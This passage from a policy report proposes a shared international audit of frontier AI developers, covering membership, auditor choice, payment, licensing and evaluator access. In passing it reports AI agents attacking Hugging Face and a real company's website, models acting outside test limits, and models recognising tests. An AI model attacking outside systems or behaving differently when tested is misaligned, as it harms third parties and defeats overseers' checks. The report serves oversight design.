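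For most of its history the group could recommend changes but could not order them. *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report* (Versluys, 2025) describes the oversight as "grounded in moral suasion". Persuasion probably worked better on Swift than it would on Larkfield. Many of the banks and other users that own Swift answer to the same central banks. The European Central Bank also holds each payment system responsible for ensuring that critical suppliers such as Swift meet the standards, so a dissatisfied central bank can press the payment systems as well. Few of Larkfield's owners or customers answer to an AI regulator.

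The overseers eventually wanted something firmer than voluntary oversight. They agreed on what a law should contain, and Belgian members of parliament drafted a bill with the overseers' technical help. The explanatory note in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2024) argues that voluntary oversight had reached its limits for some market infrastructures, though it does not accuse Swift of defying anyone. Parliament passed the bill in April 2025, four months after the members introduced it.

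The committee's final text, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025), covers providers established in Belgium that handle at least a billion financial messages a year. Swift handled 11.9 billion in 2023. These providers' duties include giving the National Bank of Belgium copies of their continuity test results and telling it what changed after a major technical incident. The full set of duties applies once the National Bank formally designates Swift, which Versluys expected in 2026.

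The law gives these powers to Belgium's central bank, not to the group. Under the scheme, the Bank of Japan, for instance, cannot give Swift orders and can only try to persuade Belgium's central bank to do so. However, members keep any powers they have under their own laws, as the American subpoenas for Swift's data showed.

Belgium took 27 years to take up the law, then passed it in four months. AI regulators should not wait that long. They could start with a memorandum and seek legal powers at the same time, since they lack the central banks' indirect leverage over the company.

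### What the agreement has to settle

No AI regulators have signed an agreement of this kind, so the terms below are based partly on Swift and the medical device scheme, and partly on argument. This section uses Larkfield's four authorities as its example.

Each member should name one authority to act for it. When Swift tried to give supervisors access to data about its customers' security, it struggled to identify the right ones, partly because some countries had several. Illinois would present the same difficulty, because its law sends the redacted audit report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

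The agreement could admit new regulators following the example of Wero, a European payment service. The central banks of the countries where Wero operates or plans to operate oversee it through a joint team with the European Central Bank. An AI scheme would also need to require that a new member's law allows it to keep the developer's secrets confidential.

The members also have to decide which developers to cover, because their laws set different thresholds. The EU treats a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while the Illinois threshold is 10²⁶. A workable rule would be to cover any developer that at least two members regulate and leave the rest to each member's own law.

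If the members followed Swift's rule for choosing the lead regulator, California would lead on Larkfield. The rule makes sense for Swift because the company is directly subject to Belgian law. But California does not require Larkfield to have an audit, so if Larkfield refused to cooperate, the state's officials would have little legal power to make it do so.

The EU's AI Office would be a stronger lead at first. It can demand access to internal systems, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed in response. A fixed term of perhaps three years would let California take over if it gained these powers. The lead would coordinate but have no extra vote.

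Swift's overseers aim for consensus, which is easier for a group whose conclusions bind nobody. Larkfield's regulators could still require unanimity for the common criteria. If Australia blocked a requirement that the other three wanted, those three could put it in their national annexes. The regulators should not require unanimity to appoint the auditor, because an annex can't settle that disagreement, and one member holding out could leave Larkfield without an auditor when Illinois's deadline arrived. Requiring three votes out of four would be safer, with a veto only for a member that documents a security concern.

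Whoever pays the auditor, the members will have costs of their own, such as the lead's staff and a secure system for documents. Suppose these come to $2 million a year. An equal split would cost each member $500,000, which is a lot for Illinois and very little for the EU. A split by Larkfield's sales in each jurisdiction would put most of the cost on the largest market, whose regulator might then expect more influence. A reasonable compromise is to divide half the cost equally and half by sales, with each member paying for extra work on its own annex.

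Disputes could go first to technical staff and then to senior officials, the two levels at which Swift's overseers already work. If the senior officials cannot agree within, say, a month, the member in the minority should attach a written dissent to the finding, and every member should act under its own law. Courts cannot enforce a memorandum, so arbitration makes sense only for the contract with the developer.

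A member whose law changes should tell the others immediately. If the change adds a requirement, the member can put it in its annex until the next yearly review. A change that weakens confidentiality is worse. If a court ordered Illinois to publish audit reports in full, for example, the other members would need the right to stop sending it confidential material the same day. A departing member should give six months' notice, and its duty to protect what it has received should continue after it leaves.

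### Which governments might join

A statement of 22 September 2026 is the best guide to which governments are willing to join such an agreement. Leaders and ministers of 21 countries signed it with the European Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Norway and Finland. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate on common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance.

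A shared audit would supply much of this, but most of the signatories named here have no regulator that could use one. The Commission appears to be the only one whose powers over frontier developers are already in force. Australia has promised a regulator and a law. Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Finland would take part through the AI Office. So would France, which is why the absence of its signature matters less than it seems. Canada, Norway and Singapore could begin as observers that read the findings, much as the affiliates do in the device scheme.

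The United States, China, the UK, Japan and India did not sign either. The UK is the most likely of these to sign later, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's upcoming G20 presidency.

The EU is also pursuing a global agreement. *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union's statement at a UN meeting in July, called it the first meeting of all UN members specifically to discuss governing AI, which suggests the talks are at an early stage. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU renewed its push after the American midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to work with Congress but expects it to take time. European campaigners have also urged EU leaders to back Canada's proposal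 for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

The Trump administration remains the main obstacle to an agreement. The EU has so far failed to persuade the president, and under the White House accord each company arranges its own audit. A new Congress could pass a law or pressure the administration, but it cannot make a federal agency cooperate enthusiastically with foreign regulators.

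The US–China dialogue on AI, agreed in September 2026, is a poor starting point for a shared audit, though it might help the two governments warn each other of incidents. Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a Dutch policy brief, notes that both countries try to gain influence by setting standards. China also requires the output of generative AI to reflect "socialist core values". The other members would not accept that as a common criterion, and an auditor who checked it in an annex for China would lose credibility elsewhere.

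The national AI safety institutes have much of the technical knowledge that the regulators lack. The UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada each have an institute or a similar body. These institutes could help write the common criteria and repeat some of the auditor's tests. But Scholefield and colleagues' plan to let the institutes pause development would require a treaty. Without that authority, an institute can advise a member regulator but cannot replace one.

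### A start among American states

Illinois and California could begin without waiting for the federal government. Illinois requires audits, and California is to publish criteria for its auditors and let them reuse similar reports. The two states could agree on one list of requirements, which auditors could apply from Illinois's first audits in 2028. New York, whose law resembles theirs, could add an annex if it later required audits.

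If the EU and Australia join, the US states may need the consent of Congress, which the Constitution requires for an "agreement or compact" between a state and a foreign power. Courts have not applied this requirement to every form of cooperation, and a memorandum that creates no legal duties is the form least likely to need consent. The states' lawyers would still want to keep its terms modest.

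Federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law, would change this route. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, Illinois could no longer require its own audit of Larkfield, and the states could at most read an audit that somebody else controlled. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and would be the natural American member of the agreement.

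This might be an improvement for a shared audit. The home government would have its own compulsory annual audit, and its regulator could speak for the whole country. A developer's framework would have to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", and the auditor would check compliance with the framework. Common criteria written in Europe and Australia could therefore enter the American audit if they became widely accepted. But the bill's official summary doesn't include foreign regulators among the recipients, so they would get only the redacted public report unless the Under Secretary or the developer gave them more.

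If the present bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A state agreement signed in 2027 should therefore let a federal regulator take over the states' seats if Congress displaces their laws. Otherwise the American part of the scheme could end in the middle of an audit.

### Starting small or waiting for Washington

The case for waiting is stronger than supporters of a small group tend to admit, because most of the leading developers are American and Washington can cut off foreigners' access to their models. Aerdts (*Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, 2026) confirmed to the Dutch parliament that European users had abruptly lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an American export control decision, which Europeans had no say in and no right to appeal. Aerdts added that the loss applied to all users.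 A similar decision could lock a foreign auditor out of Larkfield halfway through an audit.

Swift's example suggests that the group should include the United States, since the legal force behind Swift's oversight now comes from its home country. Without the United States, the group might also spend two years on criteria that a later federal law does not use.

However, nobody knows when Washington will join, and the risks will continue in the meantime. The export decision also gives Europeans a reason to want a check of their own, and the Dutch government's AI strategy already aims to reduce dependence on other countries, according to NL Digital Government. Both existing models began with a limited membership. The G10 central banks oversaw Swift for more than a decade before adding the wider forum, and the device scheme still operates without the EU. At HSBC, the Americans took the lead in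 appointing the monitor, although the parent company was in London. A foreign government can evidently take the lead if it has enough leverage over the company, and for most AI regulators that leverage would have to come from control over access to their market.

On balance, the AI Office, Illinois and California should start as a small group, and Australia should join once its law passes. The group should limit its first audits to matters that need little secret material, such as whether Larkfield ran the tests it promised before release and who approved the release. Washington would have less reason to block these audits, and the regulators would find out whether they can work together before they ask to see how Larkfield guards its weights.

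## Choosing, licensing and paying the auditor

The AI Office, Illinois and California could sign a memorandum in 2027 and still have nobody to carry out the audit. Few organisations can examine a frontier developer, and the two best-known candidates have ties to the companies they would examine. The members have to decide how much independence they can require and still find an auditor.

### The candidates in late 2026

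A public body, such as a national AI safety institute, would not depend on developers' fees. But it would answer to one government, which defeats much of the purpose of a shared auditor, and it would have to compete with developers for the same small group of experts while paying public salaries. It might also be ineligible in California. The definition of an AI auditor in the California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) covers persons, partnerships, academic institutions, non-profits and corporations, and does not mention government agencies.

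METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian organisation that tests AI models and investigates incidents, is the obvious candidate among non-profits. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

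METR also relies on developers for access to their models. It investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of free model access for the investigation, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A shared auditor would need a budget for computing as well as salaries, or it would have to ask the company it was auditing for help.

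A commercial firm can hire faster and already has offices in many countries. The consulting company Accenture has gone furthest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team of evaluators embedded at Anthropic. The team will test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The deal is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

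Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including the pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that the evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings.

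Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. A finding that delayed a new Anthropic model could cost Accenture money elsewhere in the partnership. This does not show that Faculty's staff will be lenient with Anthropic, but an outsider reading a favourable report could not tell whether the money had influenced it. If regulators applied the condition strictly, it would also rule out most large consultancies, since they earn a growing share of their income from helping clients adopt the developers' models.

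A consortium might overcome the shortage. A non-profit could test the models while an accountancy firm checked the records and controls, which is closer to its usual work. The members should make one organisation answerable for the whole report and hold every partner to the same conflict-of-interest rules. Otherwise, a firm that could not qualify on its own could do the work as a subcontractor.

### Who makes the choice

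Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor, and the FRONTIER Act would too. This has some advantages, because a developer knows which firms have the skill to understand its systems and will probably cooperate more readily with one it picked. But it is bad for independence, and AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls it the key design flaw in the IVO model.

The essay traces the model to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators that developers must pay, and to Dean Ball's version, "private governance". Supporters argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency, and that competition will keep their standards high. But competition makes firms better at whatever their customers want, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may want a quick audit with few surprises.

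Developers have more reason to seek a lenient auditor when a good report brings legal protection. An early version of SB 813 would have had courts presume that a developer with a certified model took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The final Act only makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit, so developers have less to gain from leniency. In a Connecticut pilot, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

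If the lead regulator chose the auditor instead, the developer would lose its influence, but the other members would have to trust the lead not to favour a firm from its own country. A joint panel would give every member a say and let each one check the candidates' skills. But it would be slower, and the members might choose a firm nobody objects to rather than the most capable one. A lottery open to any firm would stop anyone from influencing the choice, but it would ignore skill.

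A panel and a lottery work well together, with the panel deciding which organisations are good enough and the lottery assigning them to developers. Suppose three organisations qualify, one of them is lenient, and the scheme covers six developers. If developers choose their own auditor, all six could hire the lenient one. A lottery that gives each organisation two developers would assign only two to the lenient one, and no developer could know in advance whether it would be one of them.

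Larkfield would still have to sign the contract, because Illinois law requires the developer to commission its own audit. Unless the law changes, the members would need Larkfield to agree to hire whichever auditor the lottery assigned. In return, they could promise to accept only reports from organisations on the panel's list, so that agreeing would save Larkfield several audits. Larkfield should be able to object to an auditor that also advises a competitor, but not to one with a reputation for being strict.

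### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid the private auditor who measured its emissions. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher.

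For a treatment group of plants, the researchers simultaneously assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely passed as compliant fell sharply. These plants also cut their pollution, the result a regulator cares about most.

The Gujarat study is stronger evidence than anything available on AI audits, because it compares auditors under two sets of rules instead of relying on one scandal. The scandal usually cited is Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company and overlooked signs of fraud. That case shows that a conflict of interest can ruin an audit, but it doesn't show that changing the rules can improve one, as the Gujarat study does.

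How far the Gujarat result applies to frontier AI depends on which part of the reform produced it, and the experiment changed the parts together, so their effects can't be separated. Random assignment would probably help less with AI. A frontier developer with a pool of only three auditors could spend years cultivating all three, and could offer their staff well-paid jobs. That is harder to do when there are many plants and auditors.

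Back-checks also depend on having something definite to remeasure. A second inspector can put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a numerical limit. Larkfield's access logs are almost as definite, since two auditors reading them should agree on whether two senior employees approved a copy of the weights. But whether Larkfield "substantially complied" with its framework is a judgement, and two honest auditors could differ on it.

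Paying auditors centrally, rather than having developers pay them, matters more when there are only a handful of developers. An auditor with two clients would lose half its income if one left. Splitting six developers among three auditors therefore makes each auditor more dependent on its clients, unless somebody else pays. The Gujarat reform is a good model for an AI scheme only if the scheme copies its payment rule as well as its lottery.

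### Length of term and removal

An auditor will probably spend much of its first year learning how a developer works, so annual appointments would waste effort. The auditor would also be thinking about renewal every time it wrote a report. With a long appointment, however, the auditor may come to see the developer's staff as colleagues. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests rotating assessors after a set period, as the UK requires for auditors of listed companies.

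A four-year term with no renewal would be a sensible compromise. Larkfield's first auditor would serve from 2028 to 2031, and its successor would sit in on the final audit to learn the systems. If only one organisation qualifies, the members could at least replace the lead auditor and most of the team every four years, though the firm's commercial interests would stay the same.

The developer should have no power to dismiss the auditor. If Larkfield could end the contract after a bad report, the auditor would have a reason to soften it. The members could remove an auditor on a short list of grounds, perhaps borrowed from SB 813. Under that bill, California's agency must consider suspending or ending an IVO's designation for failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, inadequate records, lapses in cybersecurity, or conduct that casts doubt on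 its integrity or competence.

### The licensing and conflict rules

California has two sets of rules. The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) applies to every registered auditor. It forbids an audit by anyone with a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence, though a reasonable audit fee does not count as such a relationship. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, including any control they materially designed for the company. A firm also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

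The rules are weaker on auditors who move to the company they audited. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the company within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final Act only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while taking part in the audit. An auditor could sign off on Larkfield on a Friday and start work there on Monday. HSBC had to wait at least a year before employing its monitor, and a shared scheme should have a similar rule.

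California treats licensed accountants as meeting AB 1405's independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Large accountancy firms may therefore find it easier to register than a new specialist would, even though the specialist may know far more about frontier models.

SB 813 adds a voluntary scheme for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The state agency writing the criteria must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company it assesses in its operations and management. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from that company, as long as the payment does not depend on the result, and must report changes to its funding every year. The agency will consult working groups that include safety experts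 and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will have some influence over who may examine it.

The FRONTIER Act sets separate rules for its two kinds of examiner. The annual compliance auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. An IVO needs a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce, who must find that it is independent "from the artificial intelligence industry". This test is much harder to meet than independence from one client. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, for example, might disqualify it from assessing any developer.

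The Under Secretary must also find every element of an applicant's plan adequate, and would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer then failed to make. This gives an IVO good reason to look hard for problems, but also a reason to protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of. A regulator may then miss the few important recommendations in a long list.

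Losing the licence would be the main penalty, because the bill protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. It makes an exception for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which a plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense, since few organisations would accept the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But this protection is so broad that regulators, rather than courts, would have to catch careless work.

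### Could one organisation hold every licence?

Larkfield's regulators could probably all accept the same organisation, because none of the rules above requires an auditor to work for one government only.

| Authority | What the auditor needs in 2028 | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Experts in frontier model safety, on staff or under contract | Finding the experts |
| California | Nothing compulsory until 1 January 2029, then registration; IVO designation is optional | Other business with Larkfield, or controls that the auditor helped to design |
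| EU | Appointment by the AI Office as an independent expert, if the Office is to use its own powers | The Office may want an expert who reports to it alone |
| Australia | Whatever the assumed law requires | Unknown until there is a bill |
| US federal government, if the FRONTIER Act passes | The same kind of experts as Illinois for the annual audit; a licence for the IVO's work | Independence from the whole AI industry |

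The organisation would have to satisfy the strictest rule on each point, and two of the rules can conflict. AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe measures that would fix each weakness, where appropriate, and an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to recommend corrective actions. But California also bars auditors from evaluating controls that they materially designed. Larkfield's auditor could safely recommend that the two senior employees approve each copy on separate devices. If it also wrote the approval software, it could not audit that software the following year.

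A specialist that audits developers and sells them nothing else could meet all of these requirements, but none yet works on the scale the scheme would need. The FRONTIER Act's drafters evidently expect a shortage, because the duty to retain an IVO would not start until at least a year after the first IVO with room for a client was licensed. The bill would also require an annual report to Congress on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

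### Payment by developers, governments or a levy

The simplest method is for the developer to pay the auditor directly, which both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act allow if the fee does not depend on the findings. An auditor that reports unfavourable findings can still lose next year's contract or the developer's other business. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

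If governments paid, the auditor would have no reason to please a developer. But the members would have to find the money every year, and a legislature could cut the budget after an unwelcome report. Illinois taxpayers might also question paying to audit a company with $6 billion in revenue. Governments could reasonably pay for their own national annexes, which would discourage them from adding requirements they don't need.

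Under a levy, developers fund the audits but do not pay their own auditors directly. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, each company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money. That would be quick, but the member jurisdictions should not let this early contribution give the industry a say in choosing assessors.

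Suppose a shared scheme covers Larkfield and three larger developers, and that each audit costs $5 million. The members add $2 million for back-checks and $2 million for a reserve, which brings the total to $24 million a year. The four developers spend $40 billion a year on AI between them, so the rate is 0.06% of that spending.

| Developer | AI spending in the year | Levy at 0.06% |
|---|---|---|
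| Larkfield | $4 billion | $2.4 million |
| Developer B | $6 billion | $3.6 million |
| Developer C | $10 billion | $6 million |
| Developer D | $20 billion | $12 million |
| Total | $40 billion | $24 million |

Larkfield pays less than half the cost of its own audit, and Developer D pays more than twice the cost of its own. D might object, though a bigger developer probably takes more work to audit than the flat $5 million would cover. If D left a voluntary scheme, the remaining three audits, with the same back-checks and reserve, would cost $19 million, spread over half the spending. The rate would rise to 0.095% and Larkfield's bill to $3.8 million. The other two developers might then leave as well.

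The levy therefore needs a law behind it, or at least contracts that last as long as the auditor's term. Regulators cannot impose a levy through a memorandum between themselves. The FRONTIER Act offers a modest precedent, since it would charge large developers fees to run a register of them. The levy could also use the Act's definition of AI spending, which includes spending on security and evaluation. That would slightly penalise safety work, but at a rate of 0.06%, a developer that spent another $100 million on security would pay only $60,000 more.

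### The case for insurance

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues for giving insurers a larger role, using an analogy with fire insurance. A fireproof house also protects the houses next door, but its owner doesn't benefit from that protection and so spends too little on fireproofing. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread, so it has reason to pay for precautions that no single owner would. An insurer of several frontier developers might likewise pay for safety research or better tests that would help them all.

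Insurers would also have their own money at stake. If the law required developers to carry liability insurance, an insurer that accepted an overly favorable safety report would have to pay claims when something went wrong, while an auditor paid by the developer might lose only its reputation. Combining inspection with insurance is an old idea. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies grew out of an association that businesses founded to inspect and insure boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865.

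Trout (2024) proposes a government-run version. Developers above a computing threshold would pay a compulsory fee for each training run, based on the run's risk, and part of the money would fund safety research. Another variant uses catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make these bonds a condition of a developer's licence. Investors put up collateral, receive regular payments from the developer, and stand to lose the collateral if a defined disaster occurs.

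Insurers seem reluctant to cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this reluctance to what insurers cannot see, such as which models their clients use and whether those clients have the controls they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a system for verifying clients' security.

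This evidence mostly concerns businesses that use AI. An insurer of Larkfield would know which model it was covering, and could refuse cover unless Larkfield gave it access to its records. The cyber comparison is more damaging, because it suggests that insurers can stay profitable for decades by adjusting prices, without ever checking whether their clients are secure.

Insurers' incentives create two further problems for a shared audit. An insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that costs ten times the limit and one that costs a thousand times as much as the limit. An insurer also wants to know the truth about a client more than it wants to publish it. If an auditor found that someone at Larkfield had copied the weights without approval, the finding could help people who sued Larkfield, and the insurer would have to pay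 them.

Insurers would be useful customers for a shared audit because they need the information to set their prices, and a discount for a good report would give Larkfield another reason to cooperate. But they should not choose the auditor or receive the report before the regulators do. A compulsory levy is the better way to pay for the main audit, with governments paying for their own annexes. Until a law creates that levy, the first members will probably have to accept direct payment under fixed contracts that last the full term.

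### Nationality and security clearance

A member might refuse a well-qualified auditor because of where its staff or owners come from. California's two statutes and the FRONTIER Act's provisions on audits and IVOs set no nationality or clearance requirement for auditors. The bill would, however, let a developer cite American national security when it imposes limits on its compliance auditor, such as a ban on notes, similar to those Illinois allows. The members would have to agree on their own rule for excluding people, and no AI scheme offers a precedent.

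Australia, for example, could reasonably object to a firm partly owned by a hostile government, or to an individual who still had duties to a foreign intelligence service. It should not be able to object to a firm merely for being American, because members could then end up defending rival firms from their own countries. The agreement already needs a veto for documented security concerns. A member that used the veto should have to give the panel its reasons in confidence, then accept another organisation from the list unless it had a separate documented concern about that one.

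Clearances are harder because governments mostly grant them to their own citizens. Suppose the American government classified part of Larkfield's work on biological weapons risks, and only four of the auditor's 12 staff had American clearance. Those four could examine the classified part and tell the rest of the team only their conclusion. The AI Office and Australia would then be relying on four Americans for the most dangerous subject in the audit, which is close to the dependence they joined the scheme to avoid.

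The members could reduce that dependence by asking Washington to clear at least one team member nominated by the Europeans and Australians. Washington could refuse, although allies sometimes share classified material with each other's officials. It could also withdraw a clearance later without giving a reason, which would let one government remove an auditor it disliked. The contract should treat a lost clearance as grounds for replacing that person on the classified work, while the organisation keeps its appointment and finishes the audit.

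## Access to the developer's confidential information

An auditor can judge only what the developer lets it see, and much of the evidence it needs would be valuable to rivals or thieves. A sensible rule is to give the auditor the least intrusive access that answers its question. To check Larkfield's two-person rule, for example, the auditor has to know who copied the weights and who approved each copy, but it doesn't have to hold the weights.

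### What the auditor needs

| Material | What it could show at Larkfield | Harm if it leaks | Least intrusive access that answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without safeguards | Whether the model could help with an attack if its safeguards failed | Criminals get that help | Sending prompts to a model that stays on Larkfield's servers |
| Training records | Whether Larkfield trained the model to pass a particular safety test | Rivals copy expensive methods | Searching the records on site and taking away only the findings |
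| Agent transcripts | Whether AI agents broke rules while working inside the company | Outsiders see customers' data and Larkfield's code | Running the auditor's own searches on Larkfield's machines |
| Security logs | Whether two senior employees approved every copy of the weights | A thief learns where the defences are weak | Reading the relevant entries on site |
| Board papers | Whether directors saw a safety warning before a release | Traders and opponents in court gain an advantage | Seeing the full list of agenda items, then reading chosen papers on site |
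| Staff interviews | Whether people work the way the documents describe | The company punishes the employee | Private interviews on agreed subjects |

Testing a model without its safeguards is dangerous even if no confidential information leaks. OpenAI (2026) reported that models had acted outside the intended limits of tests at two outside testing partners, in evaluations with special configurations such as lowered safeguards. Anthropic had a similar problem with an outside partner, whose misconfigured test environment was connected to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Larkfield and its auditor should each check that the test environment is isolated before testing starts.

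Auditors cannot settle every question by prompting a model, because models can recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) therefore argues for letting evaluators examine a model's internal workings. Larkfield could run the auditor's software on its own machines and share the results without sharing the weights.

Sometimes the auditor also needs to keep its test prompts secret, so that the developer cannot train its model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving Google and AVERI, an organisation that promotes frontier AI audits, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

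Agent transcripts are difficult mainly because there are so many. Anthropic searched 481 million of them to find its incidents. Six people who each read one a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 450 years to read them all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, and the same method could reduce the volume. But AI summaries are not yet reliable enough to replace the originals. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

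The same investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after noticing gaps in the data. Larkfield's auditor should therefore get an index of everything the company holds and choose for itself what to open.

Security logs must still be available when a regulator needs them, but Illinois lets developers insist on review at their own premises and forbid note-taking. Larkfield could keep the logs while the auditor takes away a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Altering the file changes the code, so an inspector could recalculate it a year later to check whether the logs were the ones the auditor had read. The contract would also have to forbid Larkfield from deleting the logs, because a hash cannot restore a missing file.

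### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in giving outsiders access to its systems. On 15 October 2026, Reuters reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

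METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Reports differ on what METR cannot see. Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists customer data, legally privileged information and "certain model architecture details" as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because an auditor can still base its conclusions on information it can read but not publish.

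Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. The top tier, which METR has, adds employee-level access.

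A shared scheme could adopt the top tier's terms, but it could not make the auditor earn them from the developer. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with before, while those evaluators learn how its models operate. If Larkfield had the same policy, an auditor assigned by lottery would start in the bottom tier, and so would its successor four years later. The members should make full access from the first day a condition of the contract.

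Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners, but large banks get whole teams of examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is right if their job is to watch the entire company, but a small team can still do well on a narrow question. For example, METR reported in March that one staff member had found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents.

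### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Critics say the agreements fall well short of his promise.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the best documented. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will provide relevant code, training data, results from training runs and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unflattering.

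| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
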